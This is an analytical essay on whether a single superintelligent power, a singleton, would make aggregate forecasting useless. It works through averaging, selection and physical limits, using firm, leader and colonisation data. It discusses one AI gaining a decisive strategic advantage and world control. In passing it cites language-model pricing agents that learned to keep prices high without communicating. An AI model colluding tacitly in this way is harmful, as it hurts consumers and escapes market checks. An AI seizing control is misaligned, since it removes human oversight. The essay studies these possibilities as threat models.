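# Whether a single decisive superintelligence makes aggregate forecasting irrelevant

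## What does it mean to say that one superintelligence would end aggregate forecasting?

An aggregate forecast predicts a total, an average or a distribution across many agents without predicting what any one of them will do. Demographers forecast births this way, and insurers forecast claims. Some writers on the long-term future apply the same method to superintelligence, meaning an AI system, or a collection of systems, far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. They ask how fast a population of such minds would grow, how competition would change it, and how much energy it could use, rather than trying to guess what such a mind would think. One objection is that the method needs a population, and superintelligence may not leave one. If a single system or group gains lasting control of the world, its choices could determine every aggregate a forecaster might want to predict.

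Nobody can say which way a particular driver in a city will go to work tomorrow. She may have a child to drop off, want to avoid roadworks, or be bored of her usual road. Across two hundred thousand drivers, such reasons mostly cancel out, so the number of cars crossing the main bridge between eight and nine is close to last week's. Now suppose that one dispatcher directs every car in the city. One person's decisions now determine the count, so an engineer who wants to forecast it has to know what the dispatcher is trying to do. The engineer can still put an upper limit on the count, because the bridge has only four lanes. Working out how much a forecaster could still know about a world under one superintelligence is the same problem on a much larger scale.

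### Vinge's wall, and an answer to it

People doubted that anyone could see past superintelligence before they worried that a single one might rule. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030. He called this event a singularity, a point at which "our models must be discarded". Such minds would drive progress, including the creation of still more intelligent minds, and the new era would differ from the human past as much as humans differ from the lower animals. Vinge reported that science fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most diligent extrapolations ended in the unknowable.

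Totals may stay predictable even when individuals do not. In Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), a mailing-list debate about Vinge's idea, Hal Finney took up the comparison between humans facing posthumans and insects facing humans. A butterfly has no notion of what a person is thinking, but it instinctively avoids people as large animals, and this crude model works because some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches even thrive by living off humans, whom they cannot understand. Finney suggested that humans might likewise draw some simple conclusions about posthuman behaviour, perhaps by reasoning from selection and evolution.

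Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) argues that predictability is a matter of degree and need not decrease the further ahead we look. A forecaster who can rule out even one scenario already knows something about the future. Distant outcomes can also be easier to predict than near ones. For example, it may be hard to guess where a traveller will be an hour after setting out, but quite predictable that she will have arrived after five hours.

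Replying to critics in 1998, Vinge restated the claim in a milder form, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but he found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, concluded that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and recast the disagreement as one about timing. Vinge thought that changes most thoughtful people would accept as possible over a billion years were likely within a few years.

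The milder claim leaves room for aggregate forecasts, because a forecaster can get a total right without understanding much about the minds behind it. But Finney's appeal to selection assumes that there are many posthumans and that they differ in ways selection can act on. A forecaster who cannot predict any individual posthuman needs there to be many of them to make an aggregate forecast.

### Singletons, decisive advantages and market leaders

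In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency's most important powers are preventing any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Whether an agency qualifies depends on who else is within reach. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies could challenge it, while many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

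Under this definition, a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine so powerful that nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. Some singletons would have no ruler in the ordinary sense. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same fundamental values, Bostrom would count the cultures and their values together as the agency. A moral code could also serve as a singleton, for example one that requires its followers to favour each other. Once enough people have adopted the code and can catch those who cheat, everyone else has a selfish reason to join, and a sufficiently demanding code could then coordinate the whole of society towards common goals.

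All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race that every participant would rather avoid. A singleton need not be monolithic, and Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form one. The objection to aggregate forecasting is easiest to state for the machine or the dictatorship, where one set of goals governs decisions at the top. It does not automatically apply to a world republic or a shared moral code.

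A future is unipolar if one power, called a singleton, decides what happens at the highest level, and multipolar if several independent powers do. By this standard the 1990s were plainly multipolar, since Russia and China still ran their own affairs. Scholars of international relations often call the decade unipolar in a weaker sense, because the United States then had no equal.

A decisive strategic advantage, another of Bostrom's terms, is a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The lead required depends on the circumstances. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today, and that domination may require much more than the power to destroy. A group that could kill everyone on Earth, including itself, would still lack a decisive strategic advantage.

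A decisive strategic advantage is an ability, and a singleton is one result of using it. Either can exist without the other. A holder might decline to act, and in the blog post *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale offers the early Cold War as the nearest historical analogue. For some years the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and the Soviet Union did not. Senior American military figures argued for a preventive war, but the United States never started one. The analogy is loose, because American bombers could have ruined Soviet cities, but it is far from clear that they could have won the United States control of the planet. A singleton could also form by treaty, or through the spread of a moral code, without anybody ever holding a decisive lead.

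Pimpale would build willingness into the definition and count only advantages that the holder might plausibly use. There is a case for keeping willingness separate from the ability to dominate the world, because the evidence for ability comes from facts about weapons, factories and computing power, while willingness depends on motives and institutions.

Economic leadership falls well short of either. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the fact that countries growing at the same exponential rate keep the same relative sizes. Advanced AI might make growth superexponential, meaning that the growth rate rises with output, and a larger economy would then grow faster than a smaller one. Even so, the United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow everyone else alone, because the other countries could trade among themselves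 and, as the larger bloc, grow faster. A country would need more than half of world output and would have to stop its rivals from copying its technology, which Forethought tentatively judges would take a large and coordinated effort. A single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, though Forethought calls the prospect "strikingly plausible". A firm that only sells the most popular AI system, under laws it did not write, is far from that position.

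### The objection in premises

The objection to aggregate forecasting then runs as follows.

1. Superintelligence will give one system or group a decisive strategic advantage.
2. The holder will use the advantage to form a singleton, and the singleton will last.
3. Under a lasting singleton, the choices of one agent determine the large-scale features of the world, such as how many minds exist, how much energy they use and how far they spread.
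4. Aggregate forecasts are reliable only where many independent agents shape those features.
5. Nobody can predict the choices of a single agent far more intelligent than any human.

Conclusion: nobody can forecast the large-scale features of a world with superintelligence, and aggregate forecasting is irrelevant to it.

Premises 1 and 2 describe how the world would come to have one power. Bostrom argues that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use its superiority to keep others from catching up. He adds that the resulting singleton might be permanently stable if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge. The conclusion applies only if both premises hold, so someone who thinks a lasting singleton is no more likely than not can accept premises 3, 4 and 5 and still rely on aggregate forecasts for multipolar outcomes.

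Premise 3 nearly follows from the definition of a singleton, though "effective control" over taxes and territory is weaker than fixing every total. Assadi explains the step in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calling a future "evolutionary" if competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. A world government could prevent such a future by banning practices that bring military or economic advantage, and leaders' choices, rather than competitive pressure, would then determine what happens. Bostrom (2004) had recommended a singleton for much the same reason in *The Future of Human Evolution*. Competition among minds that can copy themselves might eliminate everything people value, and under certain conditions only a singleton could change which traits succeed. This power is a safeguard for anyone who fears where competition leads, but it removes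 the pressure that let forecasters guess the direction of events.

The conclusion requires both premise 4 and premise 5. If premise 4 is false, some aggregate forecasts remain reliable even under a singleton. If premise 5 is false, a forecaster can still predict the world's totals by studying the ruler instead of the population. Premise 5 applies Vinge's claim to a single mind, and it needs the strong version of that claim, because humans might still foresee some choices of an agent that is only "less understandable". Premise 4 concerns why aggregate forecasts are reliable, and it assumes the reason is the same for all of them.

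### Four grounds for a forecast

Aggregate forecasts can rest on at least four grounds. The first is averaging, in which independent individual differences cancel out in a large total, as with two hundred thousand drivers who each have their own reasons for taking one road or another. The second is selection, in which competition leaves in place whatever spreads or survives best, regardless of what anyone wanted. Assadi gives the example of farming, which displaced foraging because farmers were more numerous and tended to win fights over land, although early farmers were sicker and worse fed. The third is a physical budget, an upper limit that physics sets on energy, matter, computation or reach. Bostrom notes, for example, that expanding in all directions at the speed of light would add resources only polynomially, while an unchecked population can grow exponentially. The fourth is that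 most agents may share certain goals, because a means such as acquiring resources is useful for many different ends. A forecaster can then expect agents to pursue the means without knowing their ends.

Premise 4 affects each of these differently. Averaging and selection, as usually understood, involve many agents. A physical budget is defined without reference to agents, and one agent can have the same goal that a million agents might share. Many forecasts also rest on more than one ground. For example, a prediction that an advanced civilisation will spread until it uses most of its star's energy may rely on competition to drive the spread, on nearly every agent having a use for energy, and on the star's output as a ceiling. If competition disappears, the other two grounds may still hold, and the prediction has to be reworked using only those.

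## Why do averages stop predicting when one agent decides most things?

In *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences* (1742), the Scottish philosopher David Hume proposed a rule for telling chance from causes in human affairs. He wrote that what depends on a few people mostly comes from "chance, or secret and unknown causes", while what arises from a great number often has "determinate and known causes". He also applied the rule to government in his *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*, where he argued that domestic policy depends on many causes working together and foreign policy on "the caprices of a few persons".

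Hume gave two reasons why the behaviour of many people is easier to explain than that of a few. First, a slight bias in a die may not show in a few throws, but it will certainly show over a great many. Similarly, when something inclines a whole people towards a passion, some individuals escape it but the multitude does not. Second, the causes that move a multitude are coarse and persistent, so accidents and whims rarely disturb them, while the causes that move a few people are so delicate that one person's illness or schooling can divert them. Hume therefore found the rise of the English commons, which followed changes in land law and the growth of trade, easier to explain than the decline of Spain and the rise of France after the emperor Charles V. He thought that if the French rulers of that period had been Spaniards and the Spanish kings French, each country would have had the other's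 history.

The dice argument applies to any set of agents, including machines. The argument about delicate causes depends on human frailty, so it may not apply to a superintelligence, which might pursue one plan for centuries without acting on a whim. But this consistency would do little to help an outsider forecast its actions without knowing the plan. Hume's "chance" includes undiscovered causes, so a ruler with excellent secret reasons can be as hard to forecast as an impulsive one.

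### A smooth economy and one fast project

Hanson reasons similarly about technology in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. A tractor or a building can have thousands of parts, and even a spectacular improvement in one of them usually improves the whole only a little. Most innovations are small and come from the people who build and use things, so a large system tends to improve gradually. A system made of such systems has more parts and should improve more smoothly, and the world economy, which has the most parts, should improve most smoothly. World output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, which fits this argument, and Hanson could not attribute any short-term acceleration to a particular technology, although computers spread through the economy in those years.

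Over longer periods, Hanson finds exceptions. World output doubled about every 900 years for most of the last seven millennia, then the doubling time fell to about 15 years within a few centuries. Farming had brought an even larger acceleration long before that. Hanson thinks another jump is possible, after which output might double every week to every month. He thinks machines that can replace human labour could cause it, since wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. An improvement to one small sector could not, because the rest of the economy would dilute the gain. His argument for smoothness therefore holds only if no single part matters much to the total and no single change reaches every part at once.

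Late in 2008, Hanson debated a harder case with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their blog posts; "foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which builds tools that help it build better tools. UberTool keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries.

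Of anyone Hanson knew, Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 he saw that computers could help people improve computers, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Hanson asked why a small team of AI minds, or a single mind, should do any better.

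Yudkowsky answered that one project need not keep to the economy's pace. He asked why an innovation much larger than farming should not have at least as large an impact. He gave three factors to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. The first is cumulative advantage, where earlier wins make later wins easier. The second is how differently the competitors are designed, because more varied designs give more varied results. The third, which he called recursivity, is how fast a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. If that loop runs fast enough, the project's growth depends mostly on the loop and hardly at all on thousands of outside contributors. The economy's past trend is then a poor guide to the project and, once the project produces most of the world's output, to the economy too.

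Hanson did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than teams of humans with tools, but he and Yudkowsky agreed about much of the mechanism. Hanson had listed conditions that widen the gap between the best competitor and the rest, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, and conditions that narrow it, such as leaks of information and firms' need for one another's inputs. Yudkowsky accepted every item and added several. Hanson noted that life as we know it seems to have eliminated every other form of life on Earth, while farming and industry left much less inequality between competitors, mainly because information had begun to leak more easily. These cases are too few to settle which precedent AI will follow. But if Yudkowsky is right about the loop, the argument for smooth growth fails, and we can calculate how far off it would be with simple arithmetic.

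### How concentration widens a forecast

Suppose a forecaster predicts a total, such as next year's world output, to which many agents contribute. Each agent has a share w of the total, and its contribution typically misses the forecast by a proportion s in one direction or the other (s is the standard deviation). If the first agent misses by e₁, the second by e₂ and so on, the total misses by

w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃ + …

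When the misses are independent, their variances add up, a variance being the square of a standard deviation:

variance of the total = w₁²s² + w₂²s² + w₃²s² + … = s²H

Here H is the concentration index, the sum of the squared shares. Taking the square root gives the rule:

spread of the total = s√H

If agents' errors are independent, the total's spread is s√H, where s is each agent's spread and H is the sum of their squared shares. With N equal agents, H is 1/N, so the spread is s/√N. If s is 20%, the total typically misses by 0.2% with 10,000 equal agents and by about 11.5% with three. If one agent has 90% of the total and many small ones share the rest, H is about 0.81 and the total typically misses by 18%. Nearly all of that error comes from the large agent, because the small agents' errors mostly cancel.

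All this assumes independence, and agents often err together. On a snowy morning, all two hundred thousand drivers in the city have the same reason to stay at home, and the number of drivers does nothing to smooth that out. To allow for this, split each agent's miss into a part that every agent shares and a private part. If r is the correlation between any two agents, the shared part has variance rs² and the private part (1 − r)s². The private parts cancel in a large total as before, and only (1 − r)s²H of their variance remains. The shared part does not cancel at all. Adding the two gives

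variance of the total = s²[r + (1 − r)H]

With 10,000 equal agents and a correlation of r = 0.5, the spread is about 14%, seventy times what it would be if the agents were independent. Adding another million agents would barely change it, because the spread cannot fall below s√r. Even a correlation of 0.01, which a forecaster could easily overlook, raises the spread from 0.2% to 2%.

| Who makes up the total (s = 20%) | H | Spread if r = 0 | Spread if r = 0.5 |
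|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 equal agents | 0.0001 | 0.2% | 14.1% |
| 100 equal agents | 0.01 | 2.0% | 14.2% |
| 3 equal agents | 0.33 | 11.5% | 16.3% |
| One agent with 90%, a crowd with the rest | 0.81 | 18.0% | 19.0% |
| One agent | 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |

By this measure, a world of three equal powers is closer to a singleton than to a world of 10,000 independent agents. Going from 10,000 agents to three adds more than 11 percentage points to the spread, while going from three to one adds between 8 and 9. So even if a few great powers or companies balance each other and prevent a singleton, most of the benefit of averaging is already lost.

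Averaging can also fail when H is close to zero. For example, Hanson's own forecast in IEEE Spectrum is that the first human-level machines will be software copies of human brains, and that investors will copy only the most productive ones. If docile people turned out to make the best workers, a handful of them could serve as templates for most of the machine population, with trillions of copies of each. The copies would have different jobs and experiences, which would keep r below 1. But a forecaster who misjudged the temperament of the few originals would misjudge trillions of agents at once. Similarly, if nobody knows what AIs of a certain design will want, r should include that uncertainty because it applies to all of them.

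The formula does not fix the value of s. Concentrating decisions in one agent removes the reduction in error that a crowd provides, but that agent's s may be small enough to forecast well without it. A dispatcher who publishes a timetable and keeps to it might have an s of 1%, which would make the bridge count easier to forecast than it is with free drivers and occasional snow. The objection's fourth premise, that aggregate forecasts are reliable only where many independent agents shape the outcome, is therefore too strong even for averaging. But when one agent decides, a forecaster can no longer get the total right while knowing little about any individual.

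### A hundred firms in an economy of millions

*The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) quantifies the standard reason economists ignore individual companies when they study fluctuations in a national economy. If each firm's productivity varies by 12% a year, which is Gabaix's estimate for large American firms, then the output of a million equal and independent firms would vary by 12% divided by 1,000 (the square root of the number of firms), or 0.012% a year. Real fluctuations are around 1%, so economists usually explain them by shocks that hit everyone, such as wars, inflation and policy changes.

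But firms differ greatly in size. Sales of the 100 largest firms in the United States averaged 29% of GDP. Firm sizes roughly follow Zipf's law, so the second-largest firm is about half the size of the largest, the third-largest about a third, and so on. In Gabaix's simulations, a million firms with that distribution produce fluctuations of 1.4% a year, compared with 0.012% for a million equal firms. Using each firm's sales relative to GDP as its share, he put √H at 5.3% for the United States in 2008 and 22% for the average country. Multiplying the American figure by 12% gives 0.63%, and allowing for how labour and capital respond raises that to 1.7%, about the size of an ordinary business cycle.

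To test the idea, Gabaix took the 100 largest listed American firms outside oil, energy and finance in each year from 1952 to 2008. For each firm he measured the growth of sales per employee, subtracted the average growth of the group (or of the firm's industry) to remove common shocks, and weighted the remainder by the firm's sales relative to GDP. The sum, which he calls the granular residual, explained between about a quarter and a half of the variation in the growth of GDP per head, depending on how he removed the common shocks and how many past years he included. He summarizes the share as one third. It would be zero if only economy-wide shocks mattered.

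Some movements in GDP have a known cause. In 1970, a ten-week strike at General Motors helped cut the company's sales by 31%. Its sales the year before had been 2.5% of GDP. Gabaix calculates that the company's bad year directly took about half a percentage point off GDP, in a year when growth was 3 points below average. Once he includes knock-on effects, it accounts for about half of the shortfall.

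Causation may also run from the economy to the largest firms. A boom can help them more than other firms, and subtracting an average removes that effect only if firms in the same industry respond alike. Gabaix had no clean way to separate the two directions and called his results provisional.

The study is evidence that averaging weakens long before a singleton exists. The United States had more than five million firms in 1997, and no company was close to controlling the country, yet events specific to a hundred of those firms still seem to have moved GDP. Forecasters can use information about individual agents when a few of them matter a great deal. The previous two years' granular residuals helped predict GDP growth, even when forecasts also included interest rates, oil shocks and monetary policy.

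The study is much less informative about the long run, the subject of most forecasts about superintelligence. Gabaix explains yearly departures from a trend, and the trend continued after them. For example, General Motors' sales rose by 36% in the year after the strike. The company operated among customers, competitors and laws that it had not created, and a singleton would have no such surroundings to bring it back to the trend.

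The errors of a very large agent's many parts may not cancel out, since they cancel surprisingly little in large firms. A firm's units are not independent. Walmart's new supermarkets, for example, inherit Walmart's decisions. If the units were independent, a firm 10,000 times the size of another would be a hundredth as volatile. The data Gabaix reviews imply that it is at least a fifth as volatile, and perhaps equally volatile.

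### What happens to growth when a ruler dies

Companies are a weak stand-in for an agent that governs. National leaders are closer, but they often lose office because the economy is doing badly, so simply comparing growth before and after a change of leader would confuse cause and effect. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. The timing of such deaths does not depend on the economy, and they confirmed that earlier growth did not predict them.

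From a data set of more than 1,100 leaders in 130 countries since 1945, they found 57 such deaths with enough growth data. For each, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Growth changes from one five-year period to the next anyway, so they tested whether it changed by more than usual when a leader died. The variance of the changes was 31% higher than the ordinary variation in those countries would produce. From this they estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year.

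The effect came from autocracies. Across the deaths of 29 autocrats, the variance of the changes in growth was 62% higher than normal, a gap that would arise only about 2% of the time if leaders made no difference. One standard deviation of leader quality corresponded to about 2.1 percentage points of growth a year. Across the deaths of 22 democratic leaders, the variance was exactly what ordinary fluctuations would produce, but with so few cases, the test could have missed a modest effect. Among autocrats, the effect was strong in countries without political parties and undetectable in countries with them, though these groups contained only 9 and 15 deaths.

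Growth sometimes changed sharply after a leader died. In China it averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% after his death. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash. Yet across all 57 deaths, the average change was almost exactly zero. A forecaster who knew that an autocrat was about to die would have had good reason to widen the range of the growth forecast, but no reason to move it up or down. This matches the formula, in which concentrated power widens the spread of outcomes without changing the average.

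Later work supports the general finding but makes it harder to use. *Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) applied a different statistical test and also found significant effects of political leaders, particularly outside democracies. It found little evidence that chief executives affect their firms' performance, which suggests that Gabaix's large companies act as single agents but not as extensions of their chief executives. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) tried to measure each leader's contribution to growth separately and found that few were statistically distinguishable from zero. We can therefore know that rulers matter without knowing which ones were good for growth, even decades later with the data in hand. Forecasting the effect of a ruler who has not yet come to power must be harder.

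Autocrats are the closest historical example of one agent deciding most things, but they have far less control than a singleton would. They trade with countries they do not control, borrow at interest rates they do not set and depend on officials who may ignore them. Jones and Olken found no effect of leaders in the poorest countries, and suggest that weak states may be unable to carry out a leader's decisions. A singleton with effective control over its whole domain would face fewer of these limits, so its choices could change growth by much more than two points a year. But the two-point estimate depends on how much human rulers differ from one another, and we cannot infer from it how much possible superintelligences would differ.

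Autocrats also die and are replaced by different people, so over a long period outcomes average across successive rulers as well as across agents, and the same formula applies. Suppose ten unrelated autocrats each rule for ten years. H is then 1/10, and the spread in the century's average growth rate is 2.1 × √0.1, or about 0.7 points a year. A country one standard deviation luckier than average would end the century about twice as rich as one with average luck. If a single ruler stays for the whole hundred years, the spread remains 2.1 points, and the same amount of luck makes the country seven or eight times richer or poorer, depending on whether the luck is good or bad. A singleton that lasts would remove the averaging over successive rulers as well as the averaging over rivals.

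## Why do forecasts from competition fail without rivals?

Forecasts based on selection can work with far fewer agents than forecasts based on averaging, which need many agents whose errors are independent. But the agents must compete for something, differ in ways that affect how well they survive or spread, and leave successors who resemble them. A forecaster can then work out which behaviour wins under the conditions they all face, and predict that it will become common, without knowing what any of them is thinking.

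Farming displaced foraging in this way. In Assadi's account, farmers came to outnumber foragers because they got more food from the same land, and the foragers gradually moved away, died or took up farming. After thousands of years, nearly everyone was a farmer. Assadi thinks most people would probably have rejected farming if given the choice, because it harmed their health. The writer Jared Diamond called it the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi objects that it was not really a mistake, because nobody made the decision.

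Someone who knew how much food each way of life produced, and that neighbours fought over land, could have predicted that farming would largely replace foraging without asking any foragers what they wanted. The prediction would have failed on remote islands, where farming's higher yields made no difference because the foragers had no farmers for neighbours. Assadi suggests the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean as an example, because farmers could not cross the sea to reach the most isolated islanders, some of whom still live by foraging.

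### A race between the stars

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, used selection to forecast how a civilisation would spread through space. He modelled space as almost empty, with scattered oases such as stars. A seed, meaning a craft that carries whatever a new colony needs, lands at an oasis and builds up resources, which the colony later spends on launching seeds towards oases further out. Most of those seeds fail on the way. Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so whoever arrives first gets it.

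The number of a colony's seeds that survive to reach the next region of space is

G = R / (C × A)

Here R is the resources a colony can put into seeds, C is the resources each seed needs, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the trip. R is larger if the colony waits longer, C is larger for faster seeds, and A is larger for longer trips. If each trip covers a distance x and the time from one landing to the next is T, the colonists advance at a speed of x/T.

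Suppose two seeds from each colony at the leading edge survived. Some colonies could then launch their seeds earlier, with half the resources, and still have one survivor each. Their seeds would reach the next oases sooner, and after enough generations only their descendants would be at the edge. The leading edge is therefore stable only when colonists there move at the highest speed that still lets them replace themselves. At that speed, an average of one seed per colony survives (G = 1), so a colony that launches a million seeds loses 999,999 of them on average.

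Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonies take whatever supports rapid growth and move on. Those that fall behind hurry after the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations. Hanson was partly trying to explain why astronomers see so much unused starlight and matter. A wave of colonists could have passed through our region long ago and left it looking much as it does now.

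Hanson argues that if a few colonists want to press on, and raise successors who want the same, they and their successors will eventually make up the whole frontier. This holds even if nearly all of the original settlers would rather stop at the first pleasant star and write music.

Without rivals, the fact that a colony could go faster doesn't imply that colonies at the edge will go as fast as they can. A colony with no rivals can wait a thousand years and lose very little, because the next oasis will still be empty when its seeds arrive. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) writes that uncoordinated competition allows biologists to predict the rough outlines of biology from hard limits and selection. He then imagines a strong central government that keeps every colonist to one standard personality for a million years. If that personality preferred slow colonisation, colonisation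 would be slow. Hanson made only a modest claim for his detailed forecast, giving at least a 5% chance that its assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now.

The rivals also need many generations in which to compete. *Space races*, a later study of fast settlement, points out that Hanson's colonists pass through many generations because they travel short distances. It adds that settlement by long-range craft would involve few generations, and that competition within the civilisation might then lead to different strategies. For example, a wave that crosses 100,000 light years in hops of 10 light years has 10,000 generations in which faster colonists can displace slower ones. If each craft can travel 50,000 light years, there are only two generations, and the outcome may depend almost entirely on the preferences of whoever launched the first craft.

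### Wages when workers can copy themselves

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) forecasts an economy on Earth with workers called ems, short for brain emulations, which are software copies of particular people's brains. An employer can train one em for a job and copy it a million times. Hanson assumes competitive markets with little regulation, and he expects wages to collapse. Once about 1,000 scanned humans are competing for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, he expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities.

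Economists call such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib, calls Malthus's model a colossal failure for biological humans over several centuries, but thinks it applies once people can copy minds like software. Ems could also be poor without suffering hunger, sickness or pain.

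Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for a type of job falls to the cost of running one em's hardware, plus an equal share of the training cost for each copy, plus any premium needed to draw a second productive em into the same line of work. Suppose hardware costs $1 an hour and training an accountant costs $10 million. If a million copies each work for 10,000 hours, training adds only a tenth of a cent to the hourly cost. An accountant who holds out for $20 an hour will lose the work to copies of another accountant who will accept $2.

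This forecast depends on the second accountant undercutting the first, so one rival may be enough. Two equal suppliers have a concentration index of 0.5, so a forecaster would gain almost nothing from averaging. But if the two keep undercutting each other, they can drive the wage down about as far as a thousand suppliers could.

Hanson expects all the copies of one person to form a clan that discourages competition among its members, so a million accountants from the same clan may amount to a single supplier. Separate suppliers can also keep prices high. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which pricing algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without explicitly communicating, and in which agents built on language models did the same in markets with few sellers. A forecaster who counts the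 suppliers without checking whether they compete could predict a wage that is far too low.

Hanson notes that strong global coordination to regulate copying could prevent the fall in wages, although he thinks the surveillance it requires would be hard to manage. A singleton might well have that surveillance. If it owned all the ems and hardware, there would be no wage to forecast. It could run trillions of minds on the cheapest hardware, or a few thousand in luxury, and no competitor would punish it for either choice.

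### How a singleton could reverse the result

A singleton could do more than relieve the pressure that these forecasts rely on. It could make selection favour the opposite kind of agent.

Bostrom's paper on human evolution describes futures in which competition gradually eliminates what people value. In one, uploaded minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules until no conscious beings remain. In another, endless drudgery succeeds, and humour, love and play disappear. Bostrom argues that we have no good reason to be confident that evolution will avoid these outcomes, though he does not predict either, and he asks what could be done if they were the default.

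He thinks preventing ruthless competitors from arising would fail because some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure if it helped them spread. The alternative is to change the fitness function, the relationship between an agent's traits and how many successors it leaves. Laws and taxes already affect this relationship. A government could, for example, tax minds that have given up everything except work and subsidise minds that still enjoy themselves.

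Taxes and subsidies can reverse a forecast based on competition. Suppose that a population of people who only work grows by 10% a year, while an equally large population of people who also take holidays grows by 5%. After 200 years, the workers outnumber the holidaymakers by about 11,000 to one. Now suppose that a tax and a subsidy change the growth rates to 4% for the workers and 6% for the holidaymakers. After 200 years, the holidaymakers outnumber the workers by about 45 to one. Selection operates in both cases, but a forecaster has to know what the government wants to predict the second outcome, because knowing only that the workers are more productive would suggest the opposite.

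An ordinary country could not keep this policy up for long, because countries that let their most productive agents multiply would outgrow it. Selection would then reappear as competition between countries. Bostrom adds that countries might foresee this and abandon such policies early. A singleton has no outside competitors to outgrow it. He cites Hanson's colonisation race as an example of what happens without a singleton, and argues that a singleton could prevent it.

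Enforcing a rule across light years is harder than passing it, and Hanson's account suggests there might be little time to do so. While the civilisation around Earth is still growing and innovating, it can overrun an unauthorised expedition by sending richer and more advanced craft after it. Once growth and innovation slow down, the pursuers no longer have better technology than the fugitives, and a fast-moving frontier is soon beyond their reach. A few determined groups that escape then could be enough to start the race. Bostrom's solution is to send out only colonists who fundamentally want to obey the singleton's basic laws and to pass this desire on to their descendants. The singleton could postpone colonisation until it knew how to build such colonists. So the objection defeats the colonisation forecast only if the singleton forms before anyone leaves in earnest and lets almost nobody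 escape.

Economic forecasts can fail in a more basic way if the wages or interest rates they predict no longer exist, because the forecasts are then neither right nor wrong. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* expects owning capital to matter even more once AI can do human work, but it concedes that money and prices may not survive if one AI plans the whole economy. A price is what one owner has to offer another to obtain something. A planner that owns everything can move steel between its factories without paying anybody, much as a household moves flour from the cupboard to the table. The planner would still have to track what it gives up by using the steel in one place rather than another, but it would not need anything like a market price to do so.

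How long these forecasts fail depends on how long the singleton lasts. Assadi remarks that a world government that lasted a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth will remain habitable. If it then broke up, competition between the successor states could make selection a useful guide again. But the successors would start with the populations, values and technology the singleton had left them, so a forecaster could not just delay the earlier prediction by a million years.

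### Assadi's three conditions

A singleton is one of several things that could stop competition from deciding the future. Assadi gives three conditions, any of which might be enough.

The most familiar is a world government with the power to ban competitive practices.

Strong coordination among many parties could do the same without a central ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by limiting licences and dividing the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places, moved one spot along each day and policed the system themselves. Countries have also cooperated to limit CFCs, which damage the ozone layer.

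Coordination is harder when neither side can commit to keeping an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war over disputed land. They could split the land 60–40 and avoid fighting, but the stronger country might use its new land to demand more the following year. AI systems might solve this by showing each other their code, or rivals could jointly build robots that enforce their treaties. Assadi is not convinced. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked innocent but secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program changed how much data the inspection examined, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a weapon. If future AI systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may also be about as hard for them to read and alter as our brains are for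 us.

If defense is much easier than attack, groups can ignore their competitors and still keep what they have, as the isolated islanders did. Bostrom's argument that only a singleton can control evolution depends on defense being weaker than this. He distinguishes being driven to extinction from holding a shrinking share of the world's wealth, and doubts that less competitive agents could protect their property indefinitely. If they can, competition will still determine who gets the unclaimed resources, but not how everyone lives.

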